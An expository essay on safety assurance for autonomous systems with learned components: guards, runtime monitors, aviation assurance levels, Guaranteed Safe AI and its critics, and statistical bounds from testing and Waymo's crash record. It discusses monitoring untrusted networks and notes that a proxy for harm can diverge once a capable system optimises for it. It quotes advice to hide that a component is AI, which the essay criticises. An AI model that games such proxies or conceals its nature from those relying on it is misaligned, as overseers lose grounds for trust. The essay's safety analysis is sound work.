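# Bounded and Opaque Autonomy: What Explicit Guarantees Can and Cannot Certify for Systems with Learned Components

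## What a guarantee says about an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision. People tell it what to achieve, and it works out how. Driverless cars, survey drones, delivery robots and software agents all fit this description to some degree. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues would call a robot in an assembly plant automated rather than autonomous, because engineers control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict everything it does (*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, 2024).

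Many autonomous systems now contain parts that engineers trained on data instead of writing by hand. Each trained part is a large collection of numbers that works well on most inputs, but no one can read it the way a programmer reads code. This makes it hard to predict what the system will do, and harder still to convince outsiders, such as an aviation authority or the people living under a flight path, that the prediction is right. One engineering response is to let the system choose its own actions only within limits that someone has written down and someone else can check. A guarantee is a checkable promise about those limits.

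### Learned components and the loop they sit in

Autonomous machines run in a cycle. Sensors measure the world, software turns the measurements into an estimate of what is where, a controller picks an action, and motors carry it out. The action changes the world, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. A learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, can sit at any point in the loop. It may interpret the sensor measurements, choose the action, or do both.

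*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example from airports. A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the ground ahead, and a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs. Further software collects the network's outputs over 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. A controller then warns the crew. The network is one of several components, and its mistakes matter only through their effect on the others.

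Mathematically the network is a function *f* from inputs to outputs. Once training has stopped, *f* is fixed: the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. So a network doesn't fail the way a pump does, by wearing out at some unpredictable hour. Whatever randomness there is comes from the world, which supplies the images. Pai therefore defines the network's probability of failure as

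$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y)=\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr_X(x)$$

where *X* is the set of possible inputs, *y* is the correct answer for input *x*, Pr_X(*x*) is how often that input turns up, and **1**_f(*x*) equals 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The second factor has nothing to do with the network. Suppose a sign detector fails on exactly those images where the sun sits low behind the sign. At an airport where 1% of images look like that, its failure probability is 1%. Move it to an airport where 5% do, and the figure is 5%, though not one number inside the network has changed. Such a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift.

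### Bounded and opaque autonomy

A system with bounded autonomy chooses its own actions only within explicit, checkable limits. In opaque autonomy, a learned system has no explicit limits that can be checked separately, so trust in it rests on its observed performance. Bounded and opaque autonomy are two ends of a range.

A drone mapping a quarry can be near the bounded end. A trained network may choose its route, height and camera angles, while a separate, much simpler program compares its position with the coordinates that define its fence and turns it back when it gets too close (a later section covers such guards). An inspector can read the coordinates and test the turn-back program without examining the network.

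A car in which a single network turns camera images into steering angles is near the opaque end. Nothing inside the network legibly corresponds to "keep half a metre from the kerb", and the distance to the kerb may not appear as a separate quantity, so there is nothing to compare with a limit. The developer can offer a driving record instead. The computer scientists Sifakis and Harel see this as a break with the older practice of aerospace and rail engineers, who followed a "safety by design" concept. They say some carmakers turned to end-to-end machine learning to get around the technical difficulties of model-based methods.

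Most real systems fall between bounded and opaque. A car steered by one network may still have a separate emergency brake, and a drone's geofence gives little protection if its satellite receiver gives the wrong position. The labels describe how much a sceptical outsider can check about a system before it has an accident record, not how safe it is. An opaque car could have a better accident record than a bounded one.

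Together, the written limits form the envelope, which is the set of conditions, states and actions within which the system may operate. The part of the envelope that describes outside conditions, such as road type, weather and time of day, is called the operational design domain.

### The four parts of a guarantee

The guarantee "with wind below 10 m/s, the drone stays inside the fence" has a property, some assumptions, a model of the system and an argument, but only the property and assumptions appear in the wording.

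The property is the condition that must hold, in this case that the drone stays inside the fence throughout the flight. A drone that falls on a passer-by inside the fence still satisfies it. For higher-risk drones, *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), counts both leaving the permitted volume of air and crashing within it as loss of control. A mechanism that serves one property can also break another. Some drones carry a device that ends the flight immediately to stop an escape, and EASA wants developers to treat its accidental activation inside the volume as catastrophic.

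The wind limit is the only explicit assumption. The guarantee also depends on the unstated assumptions that the position reading is accurate, the battery has charge, and the drone brakes at a certain minimum rate.

The model is the simplified description of the drone and its world used to work out whether the property holds. A crude model is enough here, with the drone as a point moving in a straight line towards the fence. Suppose the drone surveys at an airspeed of at most 10 m/s, so that with a 10 m/s tailwind its ground speed is at most *v* = 20 m/s. Suppose also that the turn-back program takes effect within *τ* = 0.5 s, and that the drone then slows, relative to the ground, by at least *a* = 4 m/s every second.

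The argument connects all this to the property. The drone needs a distance of at most

$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}=20\times 0.5+\frac{20^2}{2\times 4}=60\ \text{m}$$

to come to a stop. If the program intervenes whenever the drone is heading for the fence and gets within 60 m of it, the drone stops in time. It doesn't matter what the route-planning network wanted to do, or why.

If the wind assumption fails and the wind blows at 12 m/s, the ground speed can reach 22 m/s, the stopping distance grows to 71.5 m, and the drone can end up 11.5 m outside. The guarantee is still true, because it doesn't cover a 12 m/s wind. A more troubling case is a 9 m/s wind with ice on the rotors that halves the braking. The drone then needs about 100 m to stop, even though the one condition stated in the guarantee still holds. Leahy and colleagues want methods that can distinguish a system that has left its envelope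 from a model that no longer represents the envelope properly. They also point out that designers can't model unknown aspects of the environment and have to rely on expectations.

Real containment rules have the same structure. *UK Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS Medium Risk 01 UAS.2511 Containment*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, requires that no probable failure of the drone, or of any external system supporting it, lead to operation outside the permitted volume. EASA defines a probable failure condition as one expected to occur at least once in the working life of each drone. The requirement therefore doesn't cover a fault that occurs in only one drone in fifty. A further clause requires evidence about the probability of escape, but only where the surroundings are significantly riskier than the volume itself.

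### Proved, statistical and enforced guarantees

Arguments vary in strength. The stopping-distance calculation is a proof that covers every speed up to 20 m/s and every starting point, including the infinitely many that no one will ever test, but only in the model. Engineers can sometimes prove properties of the system itself if it is simple enough. When a system is complex, as Leahy and colleagues describe, they often prove properties of an abstraction of it instead, or rely on testing.

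A statistical guarantee states a rate and a confidence level, such as "fewer than one escape per 10,000 flight hours, at 95% confidence". The 95% means that the method, applied repeatedly to fresh data, would produce a correct bound at least 95% of the time. International drone guidelines assumed that a drone leaves its permitted volume about once in 1,000 flight hours. *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), published by DCRO, the Dutch trade association for professional drone operators, used data going back to 2011 and put the rate at about once in 100,000. DCRO's members supplied the data and would benefit from a lower official rate, so a regulator has reason to look closely at how they recorded escapes. Even a perfect count would describe only the kinds of drones, pilots and places it covered, for the reason shown by Pai's formula. A later section calculates how many flight hours are needed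 to support a very small rate.

The third possibility is to enforce the property while the system runs, as the turn-back program does. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It does not require anyone to predict what the learned component will do, but the system must measure the relevant quantity correctly and have a safe action ready. Detecting a problem is easier than choosing how to respond. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects a vehicle's brakes weakening. The monitor alone cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from now on, stop altogether, or keep to less hazardous conditions.

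A serious guarantee usually combines all of these. A program enforces the fence, a proof establishes the 60 m margin, and the braking rate used in the proof is a statistical estimate from flight tests. The proof doesn't make that estimate any more certain. If all the tests took place in summer, the guarantee holds only for summer conditions, even if the algebra is correct.

### Verification, validation and the assurance case

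Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification was the right one. Aviation deliberately separates the two. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that developers should validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The industry guideline, SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), makes the same distinction.

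Suppose the surveyor draws the fence from an old map, and there are now houses in one corner. Verification succeeds because the drone never crosses the fence, but validation would have caught the houses.

Learned components blur this distinction. Pai calls a network correct when it agrees with the true function relating inputs to outputs, but adds that this function is usually unknown. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a No Entry sign, so in practice a set of labelled images replaces much of the specification. Scoring the network on such images is a kind of verification, but a good score doesn't show that the images and labels represent the job, which is a matter of validation.

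Requirements also change form as they are translated from the whole system to its components. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a limit of one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Checking that directly would mean running an unverified system on public roads for a very long time. Engineers instead derive requirements for sensors, actuators and control software that should together keep accidents within the limit, and each derivation can introduce an error.

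An assurance case combines these pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the drone, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for mapping this quarry on weekdays. The supporting claims, with their evidence in parentheses, would be that the drone stays inside the fence (the stopping calculation and the braking tests), that no members of the public are inside the fence (gates and a site log), and that the crew will not launch in too much wind (an anemometer and a written procedure). A reviewer can challenge any one of these claims. The guarantee about the fence is only one part of the case, and much of the rest is there to show that the guarantee's assumptions hold at this quarry.

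### Development assurance levels

In aviation, developers determine how much evidence is enough by first classifying each possible failure by severity. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, a major one reduces them significantly, a hazardous one may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and a catastrophic one causes multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The severity determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the parts involved must be developed. The required rigour is expressed as a development assurance level (DAL), which ranges from A, the strictest, to E, for parts whose failure has no effect on safety.

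The table gives the allowable rates per flight hour and typical levels for a primary system. They come from the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E*, a 2011 document that covers smaller aeroplanes, and from EASA's rules for drone operations in the highest of its six risk classes.

| Severity of failure | Commuter aeroplane (FAA) | Light aeroplane, typically single-engine, up to 6,000 lb (FAA) | Highest-risk drone operations (EASA) |
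|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³, level D | 10⁻³, level D | no formal analysis |
| Major | 10⁻⁵, level C | 10⁻⁴, level C | 10⁻⁴, level D |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷, level B | 10⁻⁵, level C | 10⁻⁶, level C |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹, level A | 10⁻⁶, level C | 10⁻⁸, level B |

The FAA uses the commuter rates for airliners too. A rate of 10⁻⁹ means one failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

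These figures are rough estimates based on accident history. For light single-engine aeroplanes, the FAA started from about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. Failures of the aeroplane's systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents, which gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The FAA then assumed about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane and divided this rate equally among them, giving 10⁻⁶ each.

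Rate and level appear in the same cell of the table because both depend on severity. Developers have had to meet the rates for hardware, which breaks at random, while the levels govern the search for mistakes in requirements, design and code. Level A therefore does not mean that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Pai stresses that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities.

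Learned components fit this arrangement poorly, because a trained network is software with a measurable error rate. Pai expects authorities to want both a level and a number, and shows how a number might be set for the network. In the airport example, losing the warning is a minor failure because the pilot is still watching for signs, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. An analysis of how the parts can fail together allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the learned component misses. Since an average flight encounters two signs, Pai halves that to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

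### What it means to certify something

Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. The authority decides whether to accept the evidence for a stated use. The FAA treats meeting the target rates as some evidence of compliance, "but not necessarily sufficient".

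A certificate also depends on assumptions. When the FAA accepts that a catastrophic failure will not occur in service, it assumes that the aeroplane is built to the approved design and is operated and maintained by the approved procedures. For drones, the stated use is narrower. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) ties the largest allowable rate of losing control, and the required controls on design, crew and organisation, to the risk of the particular operation, so a drone might be approved to fly over a quarry but not over the town next to it.

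Accepted assurance methods cover learned components only in limited cases. In its 2025 document for higher-risk drones, EASA does not cover machine learning and advises anyone planning to use it to talk to the agency first. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have shown that machine learning can fit ordinary development assurance up to level C in selected applications, such as reading runway signs. Above that level, the standard methods are insufficient.

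## The argument for explicit limits and the objections to it

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two specialists in critical software, make the fullest case for bounded autonomy in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They start from the way engineers have long built systems such as flight controls, and ask what changes when part of the system is a trained network.

1. Some failures do so much harm that they must almost never happen. A catastrophic failure on an airliner, for instance, should not occur even once in the service life of all the aircraft of its type.
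2. Testing alone cannot show that a failure is this rare. It would take far too long, as the next section works out.
3. Engineers normally make up the difference by understanding the design. They know how the software works, how it can fail and why it has the properties that matter, so they can draw conclusions about situations that nobody has tested.
4. Nobody understands a trained network well enough to do this.
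5. A guard, which is a simpler component that checks the network's actions and overrides unsafe ones, can be simple enough to understand.
6. Confidence in the system's safety should therefore rest on the guard, and engineers should treat the network as an untrusted black box.

None of this implies that the network performs badly. It may drive or fly far better than the guard could.

Whether the argument applies depends on how rare failures must be. Pai's sign-reading network is allowed to miss two signs in 10,000. A developer can check that rate with ordinary tests, so the network doesn't need a guard to make up for missing evidence. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, ordinary tests can't provide the evidence.

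The argument depends most on the claim that a guard can be simple, which isn't always true. The quarry drone's turn-back program only compares coordinates, but a guard that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to find the pedestrians first. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it may need AI to do so. They then want the guard to differ in design from the system it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable. But a developer who has to demonstrate the reliability of a second network faces the same opacity and shortage of testing time as with the first.

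Two networks can still be much better than one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if two components each fail once in *n* cases, and fail independently, they fail together once in *n*² cases. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 would both miss one in 100 million. But if 1% of each detector's misses come from low sun that blinds both, the pair misses at least one pedestrian in a million, a hundred times as many. A telecoms practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted separate AI systems to write the code and the guardrails around it, much as companies don't let developers test their own work.

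### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective. It requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, what hazards it poses and how the design deals with them. The contrasting approach, which they associate with the word "trustworthy", is to try to make the AI itself reliable through training, tuning and testing. They also describe the contrast as "safe use of AI" versus "safe AI".

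Most projects fall somewhere between these, depending largely on how much of the system is conventional engineering. A driverless car has a lot of it around its networks. A logistics system built for one purpose relies more on AI, but its designers know what it is for, so they can list the possible harms and work out how reliable it must be. Products that consist of a large language model inside a thin layer of ordinary software have less conventional engineering, and a general-purpose model that presses buttons on a computer screen or books travel has the least. As the share of AI in a system grows, developers tend to put more of the safeguards inside the model.

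Bloomfield and Rushby think this is the wrong way round. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they had already said that reducing a model's risks by adjusting the model is like having a fox guard the henhouse. Yet they concede that correct actions are hard to specify or check for in general-purpose models. A guard needs something to compare an action with, so their advice is easiest to follow for vehicles and machines and hardest for general-purpose models, whose developers most often ignore it.

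### From the model to the whole system

Older engineering methods also work poorly for driverless cars. Sifakis and Harel (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that vehicle software standards rely on engineers knowing the requirements at the outset, dividing them among the components, and then building up confidence from the parts to the whole. This approach fails on open roads because there are too many hazards. One catalogue for autonomous vehicles lists 176 types, and designing a separate countermeasure for each becomes unmanageable. End-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands, avoids the need for such a catalogue, but nobody can then explain what the car does.

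Sifakis and Harel recommend a hybrid design in which neural networks handle perception, while conventional software keeps a model of the surrounding cars and pedestrians, chooses goals and plans manoeuvres. Some of those goals, such as keeping a safe distance, are easy to write as formulas, and engineers can meet them using established control theory. Engineers can then verify the conventional software on the assumption that the networks work correctly, an approach Sifakis and Harel call relative verification. This still requires a definition of correct behaviour for the networks, which they expect to be probabilistic.

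They also hold that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to validate a complete autonomous system. This is in tension with the premise that testing can't establish very low failure rates. If both are right, nobody can show that a driverless car as a whole meets a one-in-a-billion target. At best, engineers can show that the car meets the target for the properties a guard enforces, while the guard's assumptions hold.

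Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, apply similar thinking to machines that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that interpret text and images. They argue that engineers should assure the whole system rather than treat a model's own scores as the main evidence. In their design, the model turns sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relations that ordinary software can check. A written contract specifies what the model must provide to the rest of the system and under what conditions. For a pedestrian detector, it would state the sensor quality and lighting the detector needs, how long each detection stays valid and how uncertain it is, and it would require the detector to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. The foundation model may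 also draft specifications and tests, but independent tools check the drafts, and a guard backs up any learned controller.

This is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge its open problems, including whether the explicit description matches the world and how to combine test results with proofs. The contract helps most when the detector can recognise inputs it cannot handle reliably, because a detector that gives a wrong answer with high confidence will not report "unknown".

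### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues take the argument furthest. They call an approach "guaranteed safe AI" if it gives an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

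The drone calculation in the previous section is a small example. Its world model treats the drone as a moving point, its specification is the fence, and its verifier is the algebra. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same arrangement for AI in general, including systems more intelligent than people.

They rank the options for each component. World models range from none at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or derived formally from physics. Specifications range from human judges' impressions to a complete encoding of everything people might want. They count a verifier's guarantee as strong only if the method at least bounds how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined. Ordinary tests don't provide that bound, however many a developer runs.

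A driverless car would have a full set of driving rules for listed scenarios. In all other situations, a backup system would maintain a smaller core of safety rules. Monitors in the car would check whether the world model's assumptions still held.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for mistakes in the world model. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

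$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and its world model is wrong once in a million steps, the proof guarantees only a 96.5% chance of an hour without a violation. Many modelling errors are harmless, so the true figure may be much higher, but the proof doesn't show that. One automotive practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* works towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. For the proof to support that target, the model would have to be wrong in fewer than three steps in ten trillion.

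*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, as the two most substantial critics. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules. A commenter replied that known physics completely describes everything in ordinary human experience. Even if that is true, it isn't enough to build the world model, because Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

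People are harder still to model. Another commenter, replying to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone would construct a safe overestimate of what human psychology can do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against every one of them. The result then depends on the size of the set. Suppose that a car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², and that its world model allows a pedestrian on the kerb to step out at any instant. To be sure of stopping in time, the car can travel at most about 53 km/h when the pedestrian is 20 m ahead, 23 km/h at 5 m and 8 km/h at 1 m, so it keeps slowing down and never gets past. To let it through, someone has to rule out some pedestrian behaviours, which again requires an assumption about psychology.

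Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, since test results also depend on such beliefs. They add that an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably only in a world that can be modelled well. But the AI's model might be another opaque network, and they admit that there may be a trade-off between how accurate a model of human behaviour is and how well people can understand it.

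Bloomfield and Rushby object instead that Guaranteed Safe AI covers only three of the eight steps they identify in developing critical systems: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the result. Hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case are missing or only implicit, and these are the steps they consider most difficult and most prone to failure.

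The largest attempt to build the tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024. It set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it cancelled a competition for a team to train specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the competition's £18 million to its mathematical toolkit. By May 2026, its new director, Ammann, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely (*Safeguarded AI*).

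Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids and water systems. The firewall would be useful, and it is a sensible place to start because it handles digital messages that engineers can define exactly. For the same reason, a successful demonstration would leave the critics' questions about cells and pedestrians unanswered.

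### Who checks the specification?

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, more of the risk lies in their assumptions. Ammann expects this, with trust concentrating in the specifications and the assumptions around them. A sceptic can object that explicit limits don't reduce the need for trust but only move it from the network to whoever writes the specification and to the sensors that feed the guard.

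Aviation gives the objection some force. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, modern aircraft have had accidents because of faulty requirements, but none because engineers failed to verify a system against its requirements. Their example is MCAS, the software on Boeing's 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed that its angle to the airflow was too steep. The developers had not dealt with the possibility that a single sensor could fail, and two aircraft crashed. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the crashes.

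Some concepts may also be impossible to specify completely. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that this is true of every ambiguous concept, such as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the related problem that a measurable stand-in for harm may closely match people's judgements in normal use but diverge from them once a capable system optimises for it. As an example of a sensing error, Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, which no rule about stopping at lights would have caught.

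The best reply is that moving the trust is worthwhile if what must then be trusted is easier to inspect. A reviewer can work out from a written requirement what should happen if a sensor fails, but has no equivalent way to read a network's weights. Engineers can also often specify safety for a whole system when they can't do so for one of its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is reasonably clear, even if nobody can write a full specification for the pedestrian detector. Neither point answers the objection for perception, where the guard may depend on a network as opaque as the one it supervises. A later section discusses that case.

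### The cost of caution

The car that can't get past a pedestrian is safe but useless. Real guards are less extreme, but they all have to act early. Sifakis and Harel stress that a monitor must detect a problem while the trusted backup can still handle it, so it has to intervene in some situations that would have turned out well. They present their hybrid approach as a search for trade-offs between trustworthiness and performance.

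Protective equipment brings its own dangers. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay must then consider what happens if that system fails. A guard that brakes for a shadow on a motorway may cause a collision. Cautious machines can also interfere with each other. Sifakis and Harel describe four vehicles at a four-way stop that wait for each other forever because each strictly obeys the right-of-way rule.

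Bloomfield and Rushby answer that hazard analysis has to cover the guard as well, and that engineers should repeat it until they find nothing new. Another remedy is to narrow the envelope. Sifakis and Harel expect far fewer surprises in geofenced areas, where developers can also install extra equipment to help the vehicles perceive their surroundings. A guard can then be less restrictive because it has less to rule out, but the vehicle can't leave the area.

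### What people hear in the word "proved"

One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* gave this advice for introducing AI components: "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". The engineering advice is close to what Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but not mentioning the AI is risky. The proof covers the box under certain assumptions, and a customer who doesn't know the box contains a trained network has little reason to ask what those assumptions are.

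People can also overrate a correct proof. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. Ammann adds that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the version of the system in use.

Defenders of explicit limits propose to counter overconfidence in certificates with a thorough assurance case and monitors that check some of its assumptions during operation. Neither ensures that people read those assumptions. But a long run without accidents can also produce overconfidence, and it provides no list of assumptions to consult.

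### The case for learning everything

Supporters of end-to-end learning argue that engineers should not decide in advance which quantities matter. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia trained a network to turn images from a front-facing camera directly into steering commands. With less than a hundred hours of human driving as training data, it learned to steer on motorways and local roads, though they never explicitly trained it to recognise the edge of a road. They argue that the conventional division of driving into lane detection, path planning and control makes each part optimise a target that people chose because it was easy to interpret, which may not produce the best driving. A network trained as a whole can adjust every stage to the final result, and they expected this to improve performance and allow a smaller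 network.

*Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), by Jeffrey Hawke and colleagues at the British company Wayve, argues that the industry's standard design rests on decisions a decade old and proposes a vehicle that learns to drive from data. Sifakis and Harel say some developers would press ahead and accept the risks because they expect the benefits to be so great. If learned driving systems turn out to be safer than human drivers, demanding guarantees that nobody can yet supply could delay the systems and lead to more deaths.

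This is a serious argument about performance, while Bloomfield and Rushby's premises concern evidence, so both sides could be right. Bojarski and colleagues count the absence of stages chosen for human convenience as an advantage, but that absence also puts such a car near the opaque end of the range.

In practice a developer can combine the two. In the guarded design that Sifakis and Harel describe, the untrusted part can be anything, including a single network that does all the driving. The guard then needs its own means of detecting what is on the road, which adds cost and brings back the perception problem. Successful learned systems may also have other kinds of limits. Waymo's driverless cars, whose crash record the next section examines, carry passengers only in areas the company has selected.

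Without a guard, trust in a system depends on its record, and the conditions behind that record can change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would make the cars less safe than their record indicates. The software can change as well, since manufacturers now modify critical software over the air, as Sifakis and Harel note. The network driving a car today may therefore not be the one that produced last year's good record.

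## What testing and operating records can establish

How much a good record proves depends on its length and on how rare a failure it has to rule out. Simple arithmetic gives the required length.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. It then gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high *p* makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out every *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest *p* left satisfies

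$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so 1,000 trials without a failure give a limit of about three in 1,000. The same rule works if *n* counts hours or miles. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

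Pai's sign-reading network, which is allowed to miss two signs in 10,000, would have to read 15,000 signs without a miss to show that it meets that limit. At two signs per flight, that takes 7,500 flights, which an airline could manage. A flight control system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take over 340 years.

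Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also showed that engineers could not avoid it by writing several versions of a program separately, testing each to a modest level and multiplying the failure rates. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, and demonstrating that takes as much testing as the method was meant to avoid.

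Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, we can give only about even odds that it will run for another *n* hours without failing. If every probability of failure per trial seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of *m* more clean trials after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about a half when *m* equals *n*. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this to aircraft in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, where even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion hours of testing.

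### Miles, injuries and deaths

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the bound to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 10.9 deaths per billion miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

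Waymo has driven almost the smaller distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta metropolitan areas. In its own analysis, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, 82% fewer than the about 1,020 expected with human drivers.

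The comparison is more careful than most. Waymo gets its own crash data from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares only passenger vehicles on surface streets. This leaves out freeways, where some of its cars have had trouble (see the next section). Waymo also weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for time of day, because it has no hourly mileage data for human drivers.

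Waymo also assumes that police records miss 32% of human injury crashes. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. A more serious complaint is that the human group includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its cars' effect on roads as they are. It also cites a stricter comparison, made with the insurer Swiss Re, which found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers.

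In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, did their own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes overall among those that a person would normally report to the police.

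So the evidence on injuries is strong. Evidence on deaths is much weaker, because deaths are so rare. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo in those 271.3 million miles, the upper limit would be

$$\frac{3}{271.3\ \text{million}}\approx 11\ \text{deaths per billion miles}$$

which is about the human rate. A perfect record would have just failed to show that Waymo matches the average American driver.

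Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths, saying it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison, but other sources describe at least two fatal crashes in this period. DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data* lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding Tesla hit stopped cars, including a Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park and was thrown into the path of another car. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 7.4 per billion, with an upper limit of about 23. Either a fleet much safer than human drivers or one twice as dangerous could have produced this record.

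Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly. But the human rate also includes drivers who were hit by someone else, so excluding such crashes only for Waymo would make the comparison unfair.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers. Its figures imply three such crashes, against about 58 for human drivers. Even at the upper confidence limit for three events, the reduction would be about 87%, if the human figure is right. It's reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a fleet with so few serious crashes. That inference assumes that the fleet's serious crashes are about as likely to kill as human drivers' are, but a learned system might fail in rare ways that human drivers don't.

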